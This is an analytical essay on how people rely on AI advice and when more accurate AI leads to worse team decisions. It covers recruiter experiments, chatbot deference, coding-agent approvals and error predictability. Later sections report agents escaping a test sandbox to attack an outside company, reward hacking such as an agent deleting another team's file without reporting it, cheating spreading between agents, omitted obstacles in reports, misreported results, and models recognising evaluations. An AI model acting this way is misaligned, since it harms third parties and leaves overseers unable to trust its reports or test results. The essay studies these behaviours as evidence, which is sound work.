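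The trade-off looked steeper in six experiments where the extra automation chose actions instead of only analysing information. The correlations in those experiments were .68 and −.90, though few of the six seem to have tested people taking over from the automation. People who make the choices themselves may stay familiar enough with a task to resume it.

The meta-analysis used rankings, so it shows the direction of these effects but not their size. Most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict how people will perform in complex real work. The experiments also varied how much of the task a system did, which is different from how often it was wrong.

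### A model of when people skip the check

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a mathematical model to show how a more accurate AI could lead to worse decisions. A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good, and the AI gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. The probability density of s is a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for bad ones, where a is the AI's precision. If a is 1, the scores are random. As a rises, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0.

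If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can accept the AI's verdict or investigate. Investigating costs C and always reveals the right answer. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, so investigating is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake without it is greater than C. So the recruiter skips it when P is below C or above 1−C.

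Suppose C is 0.1. The recruiter skips the investigation when the odds are better than 9 to 1 that the AI's verdict is right. A bad candidate gets through if their score is high enough to produce those odds, which happens when s/(1−s) is greater than 9^(1/(a−1)). Good candidates are turned away just as often, because the model is symmetrical. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

team error = (1/(1 + 9^(1/(a−1))))^a

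The formula gives these results for three AIs:

| Precision (a) | Error of AI alone | Decisions left unchecked | Error among unchecked decisions | Team error | Average payoff to recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 59% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.98 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent, the team's error rate rises by more than half. Each unchecked decision is less likely to be wrong, but the recruiter leaves almost three times as many unchecked. With the best of the three AIs, unchecked decisions are so rarely wrong that the team's error rate falls again.

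The recruiter is better off with each improvement in the AI, even when accuracy dips, because the effort saved outweighs the loss in accuracy. If mistakes harm only the recruiter, this is a reasonable trade. But a wrong decision may also harm a rejected candidate or the employer. In this example, moving from the weakest AI to the middle one does more harm than good if the total harm from a mistake is more than seven times the harm to the recruiter.

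Underestimating the AI makes the team more accurate in this model. If the recruiter has the middle AI but believes it is the weakest one, team error falls from 1.6 to 0.1 per cent. The extra checking lowers the recruiter's payoff slightly, from 0.94 to 0.93. Describing an AI modestly could therefore make it safer to use, if people believe the description and check more.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that investigating always reveals the truth. Suppose instead that a careful recruiter still gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, whatever the AI's verdict. Team error is then about 5.8, 4.2 and 1.3 per cent with the three AIs, so each improvement in the AI reduces error. The team still does slightly worse with the weakest AI than with no AI, which would give 5 per cent. Dell'Acqua argues correctly that the tension between AI quality and human effort remains when people are imperfect,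 but it matters much less if they aren't far more accurate than the AI.

### Testing the model on recruiters

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so their test scores supplied the right answers.

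Chance decided whether a recruiter worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They assessed four résumés alone and eight with any AI they had been given, learning each time whether they were right. The last 32 résumés, which came without feedback, provided the main results:

| AI's accuracy | Agreement with AI | Right decisions | Seconds per résumé |
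|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75-per-cent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85-per-cent AI, a clearly significant difference. They did not open significantly more sections of the résumés, so the evidence that they put in more effort is mainly the extra time.

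The evidence that recruiters with the worse AI made better decisions is much weaker. The one-point gap in right decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell’Acqua also used a ten-point measure that gave more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones. On that measure, they scored about 7.4 and recruiters with the better AI scored about 7.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments).

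The 75-per-cent AI mostly helped experienced recruiters, raising their share of right decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters. But the near-perfect AI helped experienced recruiters less, raising their share by 10.9 points, compared with 16.8 points for the less experienced. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters were more willing to overrule an AI, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is almost always right. The groups were small, so these differences are uncertain.

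Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration* that the 85-per-cent AI would have done far better alone than the recruiters using it, who were right only about 74 per cent of the time. By that standard, they relied on it too little, even if they spent little time. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, although Ethan Mollick incorrectly writes in *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage Collins quotes, that they made worse ones.

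The 53 per cent agreement figure for the recruiters and the weakest AI is also puzzling. If each was right about 75 per cent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they should have agreed on about 63 per cent of candidates. Agreement of only 53 per cent would mean that the recruiters avoided nearly all of the AI's mistakes but made almost as many different ones. These figures are statistical estimates adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics, so they may not be exact shares.

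Even the difference in time may not come from accuracy alone. The instructions said that the better AI had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had been performing "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that these words mattered more than the percentages, and suggests giving the better AI the more modest description, which might keep recruiters attentive without the need for a worse AI.

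Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to. The experiment covers only one narrow task, and the recruiters could not reliably find the right answer by trying harder, although people in the model can.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Recruiters overruled even a near-perfect AI in about 15 per cent of cases, but people can defer far more to a chatbot. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some people could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others.

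In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half the problems. When they consulted it, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent of the problems when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones, compared with 45.8 per cent for people without it. Those with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall, at 77 per cent compared with 65 per cent for those without it.

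The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm from the chatbot's mistakes. Its right answers raised scores more than its wrong answers lowered them, so if people behaved the same way with other chatbots, one that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time would improve their overall score.

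In a later experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20 per cent among people without rewards or feedback. Even so, they solved only 45.5 per cent of the problems when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they had no chatbot.

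Shaw and Nave did not compare better and worse chatbots, so their results can't show that accuracy caused the deference. But people who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, and that trust may come partly from good experiences with other chatbots.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a user's behalf. Many ask permission before they act, so the user can stop a harmful command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. Users do reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes.

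A controlled test gives better evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

This looks very much like the complacency that Bainbridge described, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

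Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people gained experience with the coding agent, they more often let it act without asking for approval, but also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent among newer users. Experienced users may have stopped inspecting every step and started watching for signs of trouble.

That could be a sensible use of attention, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions caught more errors. Someone who is asked to approve every action also has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse. The agent asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may have come from users adjusting the settings to suit them.

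### When an AI is good enough to leave alone

An AI that needs no checking would avoid the problem. In Dell'Acqua's model, team error falls towards zero as the AI approaches perfection. In the experiment, recruiters with the near-perfect AI made the best decisions, and they would have done even better if they had never overruled it.

Before that point, improving the AI can lead to more mistakes. In the example where checking costs 0.1 and always works, team error peaks when the AI is wrong about 14 per cent of the time. A team whose AI is wrong 25 per cent of the time makes fewer mistakes after an upgrade only if the new AI is wrong less than about 5.4 per cent of the time. These figures depend on the assumptions, but they show how an AI could improve a great deal before the decisions made with it improve at all. Driver-assistance systems that work almost all the time raise the same concern.

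Users may not know when an AI has left this range. An AI that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 answers in a row right, so a short run of success is weak evidence that it is reliable. Once people stop checking, they stop learning how often it is wrong. A good average can also hide frequent failures on unusual cases if the AI handles routine ones almost perfectly.

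Fading skills could make the range more dangerous. The effort of checking is fixed in the model, but in practice checking takes more effort for someone out of practice. If that effort doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, team error with the middle AI rises from 1.6 to 3.7 per cent, even though the AI is no worse.

Deliberately using a worse AI is still a poor way to keep people alert. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* interprets Dell'Acqua's results as a reason to design AI tools that keep people attentive, for instance by flagging borderline cases or asking people to consider a case before they see the AI's recommendation.

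Better incentives could also help. Doubling the value of a right decision to the recruiter in the model cuts team error with the middle AI from 1.6 to about 0.6 per cent, lower than with the weakest AI under the original incentives. Real people may respond less than the model predicts. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people with both rewards and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers they received.

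## When predictable errors matter more than accuracy

Checking takes less effort when people know which answers need it. Someone who knows that an AI is bad at dates but reliable on everything else can look up the dates and accept the rest. If another AI makes half as many mistakes but they could be anywhere, its user has to check everything or risk missing a mistake. The less accurate AI can then be safer to use, because people can learn where it makes mistakes.

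### A stronger model used for the wrong questions

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

If a user discovers that the arithmetic model can do only arithmetic, they will ask it nothing else, and every answer they get will be right. A user who sees the calculus model solve multivariable problems may assume that it can do the easier kind too, much as people in other tasks expect AI to do better on what humans find easier. If they ask it all three kinds of question equally often, two-thirds of its answers will be right.

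Vafa and colleagues express a model's performance on the questions people choose to ask as

performance in use = Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model, x is a question, and h(x|f) is the share of the questions people ask the model that are x. The value of t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sum runs over all questions.

An ordinary benchmark puts the same questions to every model, so a model that correctly answers every question its rival does, plus others, can't score lower. But when people choose the questions, h can differ between models. Vafa and colleagues prove that, for any such pair, some choice of questions would reverse the order, as long as each model gets some questions right and some wrong. Giving the stronger model only questions it fails would do this, but few people would choose questions that badly.

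Accuracy in use also doesn't count the questions people don't ask. Suppose someone has 30 questions of each kind. The arithmetic model gives them 30 right answers and leaves them 60 questions to solve some other way. The calculus model gives them 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If leaving a question unanswered does no harm, they are worse off with the calculus model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

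### What people would expect of GPT-4

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions, and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight real models after seeing one answer.

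Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for how well its results matched these expectations. The score depends on how confident people need to be before they use a model. At a 50 per cent threshold, right and wrong answers count equally, but at 99 per cent a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one.

| Confidence needed | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
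| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50 and 90 per cent, but worst at 99 per cent. Alpaca, which scored worst at 50 per cent, scored best at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

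The evidence for this is weak. The high-stakes gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is only 0.013, and each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the gap may well be due to chance. At 99 per cent, the score mostly reflects how much people would doubt a model's ability to answer the questions it gets wrong. On average, they would give GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of correctly answering the questions it fails, and Alpaca about 61 per cent.

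A model's score also barely improves when it fails less often. Suppose one model fails 20 questions in 100 and another fails 60. With those expectations, people would wrongly expect success about 12 times with the better model and 37 times with the worse one. So the study suggests that people are no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than a much weaker model's, but it doesn't show that they would encounter more mistakes with GPT-4. All eight models are now old, and regular users see far more than one answer before they decide what to ask.

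### Learning where an AI fails

People can learn which cases an AI gets wrong if the pattern is simple enough. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with a game set on an assembly line. Participants decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They couldn't judge the objects themselves. If they accepted Marvin's answer, they earned 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 when it was wrong. They could instead press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. To make money, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

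In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One participant learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. This person took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

People earned more when one rule described Marvin's errors (such as red squares) than when they had to learn two (red squares and small circles). They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Randomness in the errors also made them harder to learn. When Marvin failed on 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on others, people's choices still improved with practice. When it failed on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the rest, their choices barely improved.

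The payments may explain part of that last result. Accepting Marvin's answer earns 4 cents on average if it is always right, but only 1 cent if it is right 85 per cent of the time (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so people who stopped accepting its answers gave up very little. The researchers also excluded the worst-performing quarter of participants, so learning may be harder than the results suggest. It is surely harder with a chatbot, because users ask about many subjects and often never find out which answers were wrong.

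What people learn about an AI can also go out of date. Suppose an AI diagnoses 80 of a doctor's 100 patients correctly. The doctor can recognise the 20 it gets wrong and diagnoses them correctly without it, so all 100 patients get the right diagnosis. An update then raises the AI's accuracy to 90 per cent, but its 10 errors are all among the patients for whom the doctor has learned to trust it. If the doctor keeps relying on it for the same patients as before, 10 of them now get the wrong diagnosis.

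Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if the AI still succeeds where users have come to expect it to. In the example, the new AI is still right on 70 of the 80 patients the old one got right, so its compatibility is 87.5 per cent. In three high-stakes domains, they found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalising new errors during retraining, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility. Telling users what has changed might also help, if the change is simple enough to describe.

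### When to accept a confident answer

People may not need to learn an AI's error boundary if it reports its confidence. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, work out when a person should accept the AI's answer. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −β. Solving the task without the AI subtracts λ for time and effort, and the person gets it right with probability a.

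If the AI's confidence p is accurate, accepting its answer is worth p − (1 − p)β on average. Solving the task is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

p(1 + β) − β ≥ a(1 + β) − β − λ

which simplifies to

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

Suppose the person is always right (a = 1) and solving the task themselves carries a penalty of 0.5. If the penalty for a mistake is 1, they should accept AI answers with at least 75 per cent confidence. If it is 9, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. A less skilled person should accept more answers, so for someone who is right 80 per cent of the time (a = 0.8), the threshold is 55 per cent when the penalty for a mistake is 1.

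Below the threshold, the AI's accuracy makes no difference, because the person ignores its answer. A less accurate AI can therefore be more useful if it is right more often when it is confident. The table compares two imaginary AIs on 100 tasks, using the 75 per cent threshold:

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers above the threshold | 40 (36 right) | 50 (48 right) |
| Answers below the threshold | 60 (42 right) | 50 (25 right) |
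| Accuracy alone | 78% | 73% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 2 |
| Average payoff to the team | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Bansal and colleagues tried to produce such AIs by training models to maximise the team's payoff instead of their own accuracy. They tested two types of model on four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, and simulated the person with the rule above. The new training raised expected payoff in six of the eight comparisons, but realised payoff, which is calculated from the number of right and wrong decisions, fell in all eight.

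The two measures can diverge because expected payoff rises when a model becomes more confident in a right answer, even if the person would have accepted that answer anyway. On one credit dataset, the retrained model became uncertain about every case, so the person had to decide them all. Expected payoff rose from 0.487 to 0.500, while realised payoff fell from 0.575 to 0.500. The retrained models did better on a dataset the researchers had designed to illustrate the idea, where realised payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654 although accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points.

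The argument that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate is sound, but these experiments don't show a reliable way to build a better one. The rule also works only if the AI's confidence is accurate. Bansal and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous in real use, because people who always accept confident answers will miss the mistakes the AI makes confidently.

### Language models that fail at easy things

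Real language models can have error boundaries as strange as the calculus model's. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. The tasks included addition, anagrams, and questions about geography and science. They estimated how hard people would expect each question to be, and sorted the models' responses into right, wrong and avoided.

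The larger models trained to follow instructions got more questions right, and rewording a question affected them less. But they still failed some questions that people find easy. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Early models were so bad at addition that nobody relied on them for it. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, so a user had no reason to expect a failure on 3,913 + 92. The later models also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, which people often failed to spot.

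"Less reliable" in the paper's title therefore means that errors don't follow a pattern people can use, not that the models were less accurate overall. The fall in avoidance is also less worrying than it sounds, because Zhou and colleagues counted irrelevant text as avoidance, and irrelevant text isn't a sign of caution.

That study is now dated, but later work has tested parts of its argument on newer models. Zhou and colleagues collected examples of similar failures in systems such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures are. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on most of the tests it examined, the majority of the models' apparent errors came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. After the researchers fixed these problems, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every test.

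*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports failures on tasks that are simple but tedious. For example, models could reliably count how often one word appeared in a text but did much worse when counting several words at once. People lose count too, so users might anticipate this kind of failure more easily than a mistake in simple addition.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that AI agents' capability had improved faster than their reliability. Larger models were generally better calibrated, so their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but they were often less consistent. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics questions without solving them. The ratings identified the very hardest questions but otherwise did little to predict whether the models would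 succeed. Adding a red herring to a question lowered the chance of a right answer by about 13 percentage points on average, with the largest drop on questions the model had rated easy. A warning based on those ratings would miss many of the errors.

*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* gives a more encouraging example. The models answered nearly all the questions correctly, and their errors were concentrated in questions that involved updating probabilities in light of evidence or areas where scientific knowledge was changing. A geneticist could remember to check those answers. A second model would be a poor check, however, because models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions.

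Strong models can still be hard to predict, but some have error boundaries that people could learn. Repeating Vafa and colleagues' survey with current models would show whether people have got better at anticipating the models' mistakes. In the 2026 diagram experiment, people bid about as much after failures on easy tasks as after failures on hard tasks, so users may not treat easy-task failures as a special warning.

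### Why better AI can stay uneven

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a bridge to explain why an AI can improve and still surprise people. The pylons are tasks the AI can do, and the planks between them are its guesses about everything else. Long planks sag more than short ones. Suppose half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long planks, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

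A benchmark that weights every gap equally would therefore make the bridge look safer than it is. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but people still walk 80 per cent of the distance on the weaker planks across the long gaps. Someone who can see the pylons can use the short planks and find another way across the long gaps.

Gans's full model can be used to calculate the value of this knowledge. Let R be the error a user can tolerate divided by the AI's average error (both measured as squared errors), and let a perfect AI have a value of 1. A user who can't tell where the AI is reliable gets a value of 1 − 1/R from using it for every task, so it is worth using only if R is above 1. A user who can tell how reliable it is on each task uses it only where it helps, and always gains something.

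At R = 1, the uninformed user gains nothing, while the informed user gains about 0.34 under Gans's formula. To gain as much, the uninformed user would need R to be about 1.5, which means cutting the AI's average error by a third. But at R = 5, the uninformed user gets 0.8, and knowing where the AI is reliable adds less than 0.001. In this model, predictability matters most when an AI is barely good enough for the job. Even a very capable AI can be barely good enough when the stakes are high, because the user can tolerate so little error.

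Gans assumes that the tasks an AI can do are scattered at random and that improvement adds more at random. But developers who worked on the weakest areas first could make an AI's abilities more even while improving its accuracy. Gans's model shows how unevenness could persist as AI improves, but it isn't evidence that unevenness must persist.

### Predictable systems don't have to be weak

Weak systems are predictable when they always fail at something, as early language models did at addition, but they can also be erratic. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models kept following an instruction when the request varied slightly. On word-count instructions, GPT-5's score fell from 96 to 88 per cent under this stricter test, while that of a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 83.1 to 40 per cent. Someone who tried the weaker model only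 once could easily have misjudged how reliable it was.

More capability doesn't guarantee consistency either. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of how models fail, found that models behaved more incoherently the longer they spent reasoning and acting. In several settings, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. A medical assessment study, also titled *Beyond accuracy*, ran twelve models three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run. Such failures are a serious nuisance, but a run that produces nothing is easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer.

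A more cautious AI doesn't necessarily help people more. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, had 78 professionals mark faces in videos so that software could blur them. A "restrained" AI marked only faces detected with high confidence. A "zealous" one also marked doubtful ones, so it missed fewer faces but raised more false alarms. The two scored similarly on a standard measure that combines both kinds of error, but people working with the zealous AI finished significantly faster and missed fewer faces.

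This happened because the zealous AI's extra errors were easy to see and quick to fix. An annotator can delete a false detection with two clicks, but may have to draw and adjust a missing box across many frames. When false alarms take longer to investigate, the restrained AI could well be the better choice.

An AI can also help people by showing which of its answers are doubtful. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite earlier research showing that a less accurate AI can improve a team's performance if its confidence distinguishes better between its right and wrong answers. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 questions right but sounds equally sure of every answer, and its user accepts them all. Another AI gets only 80 right, but it flags 25 answers as doubtful, including 18 of its 20 mistakes. Its user accepts the other 75, of which 73 are right, and answers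 the flagged questions without help. If the user gets 20 of those 25 right, the total is 93, compared with 90 for the first AI's user.

The less accurate AI leads to better results here because it gives warnings, and a stronger AI could give them too. If the AI with 90 per cent accuracy flagged 15 answers, including 8 of its 10 mistakes, the same user would end up with 95 right answers and have fewer questions to work through.

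## Whether distrust of more capable AI is justified

Some people distrust more capable AI because they fear it is more dangerous, even if it makes fewer mistakes. It can do more damage when it goes wrong, and its mistakes are harder to spot because it no longer makes the obvious ones. It may be better at persuading people, including those who had doubts. It may also detect when it is being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

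A simple formula shows what this argument leaves out:

expected harm per task = p × u × d

Here p is the chance that the system does something wrong, by mistake or by breaking the rules, u is the chance that nobody stops it, and d is the damage that follows. The argument gives reasons to expect u and d to rise with capability and a reason to doubt measurements of p, but it doesn't show that p rises. If a new model's failures are twice as likely to go unstopped and do ten times the damage, the new model is still safer than the old one if it fails less than one-twentieth as often.

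### More ability to do damage

The claim that more capable AI can do more damage is the easiest to support. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents not capable enough to escape would have done no damage outside the test, however they behaved inside it.

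A system can become more dangerous in this sense while its conduct improves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released later, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, and also calls the model the company's best aligned with what people intend. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but they are compatible, because greater ability raises d and better conduct lowers p.

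### Mistakes in open-ended work

Benchmarks mostly use tasks that are easy to grade. The research group Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the November 2026 round, reported in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so someone choosing between them by benchmark score would have missed this difference.

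In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own work. They did better on some narrower tasks, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such a mistake from the previous round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their limit on output length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up would have found the result plausible, and would have had to check the experiment's settings to discover that it was false.

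Every model failed every task, but the way tasks were selected makes this result less informative. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and a test that drops tasks once AI can do them will tend to consist of tasks AI fails. The sample is also small, with 11 tasks in the October round, all from one organisation's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

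*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), a review by a writer who had early access to the model, reports that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. That fits Epoch's findings. But neither source compared how often users miss a strong model's mistakes and a weak one's, so they are only indirect evidence that u rises with capability.

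### How often agents cheat

An agent can also cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. It passes the check on a task without doing what the task was for, or does something it shouldn't to get the task done. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such behaviour. In one of its scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

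Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average rate of cheating across 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that these cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The results for nine of the 20 models were:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
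| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

More capable models are not always less trustworthy. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead Epoch's index and are among the models that cheat least in this ranking. Newer models also cheated less than older ones from the same company. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1 per cent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent with Opus 5.5, and every Gemini 4 model that Gray Swan tested cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

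The differences in cheating rates are large enough to matter even if a more capable model's cheating does more damage. If people were equally likely to catch both models cheating, a cheat by GPT-6.2 Astra would have to do about 64 times as much damage as one by Grok 4.7 for the two models to do equal harm per task.

These results don't show that capability makes models honest, because the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and developers' methods may matter more than their models' capability. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in July 2026, after testing five models on cybersecurity tasks with set rules. It thought that cheating depended heavily on how developers had trained a model, and not only on its capability. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos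 Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

An older experiment suggests the opposite. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 per cent of runs, while the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36 per cent. A model has to find a loophole before it can use one, so cheating may well increase with ability until training reduces it. Cheating therefore has no fixed relationship with capability, and buyers need to check the particular model's record.

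### What 25 scenarios leave open

With only 25 scenarios, the estimates are rough. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8 per cent could mean that it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, so some of the differences among the leading models could be due to chance, but the gap between them and Grok 4.7 is far too large for that. A small set of scenarios can also miss a serious weakness, just as a short run of right answers can give little idea of how often an AI is wrong.

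In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat. When the cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of teammates who saw it cheated too. A low rate of cheating among agents working alone may therefore be a poor predictor of how often they cheat in a team. Cheats are also difficult to count. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on human inspectors or AI judges to spot them, and that both can be unreliable.

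Even a model that doesn't cheat may not report honestly on its work. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) acknowledges that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A user who isn't told about a missing file may think an incomplete job is finished. An instruction in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions.

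The most serious doubt is about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's safety report on the models, quotes the report's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves otherwise.

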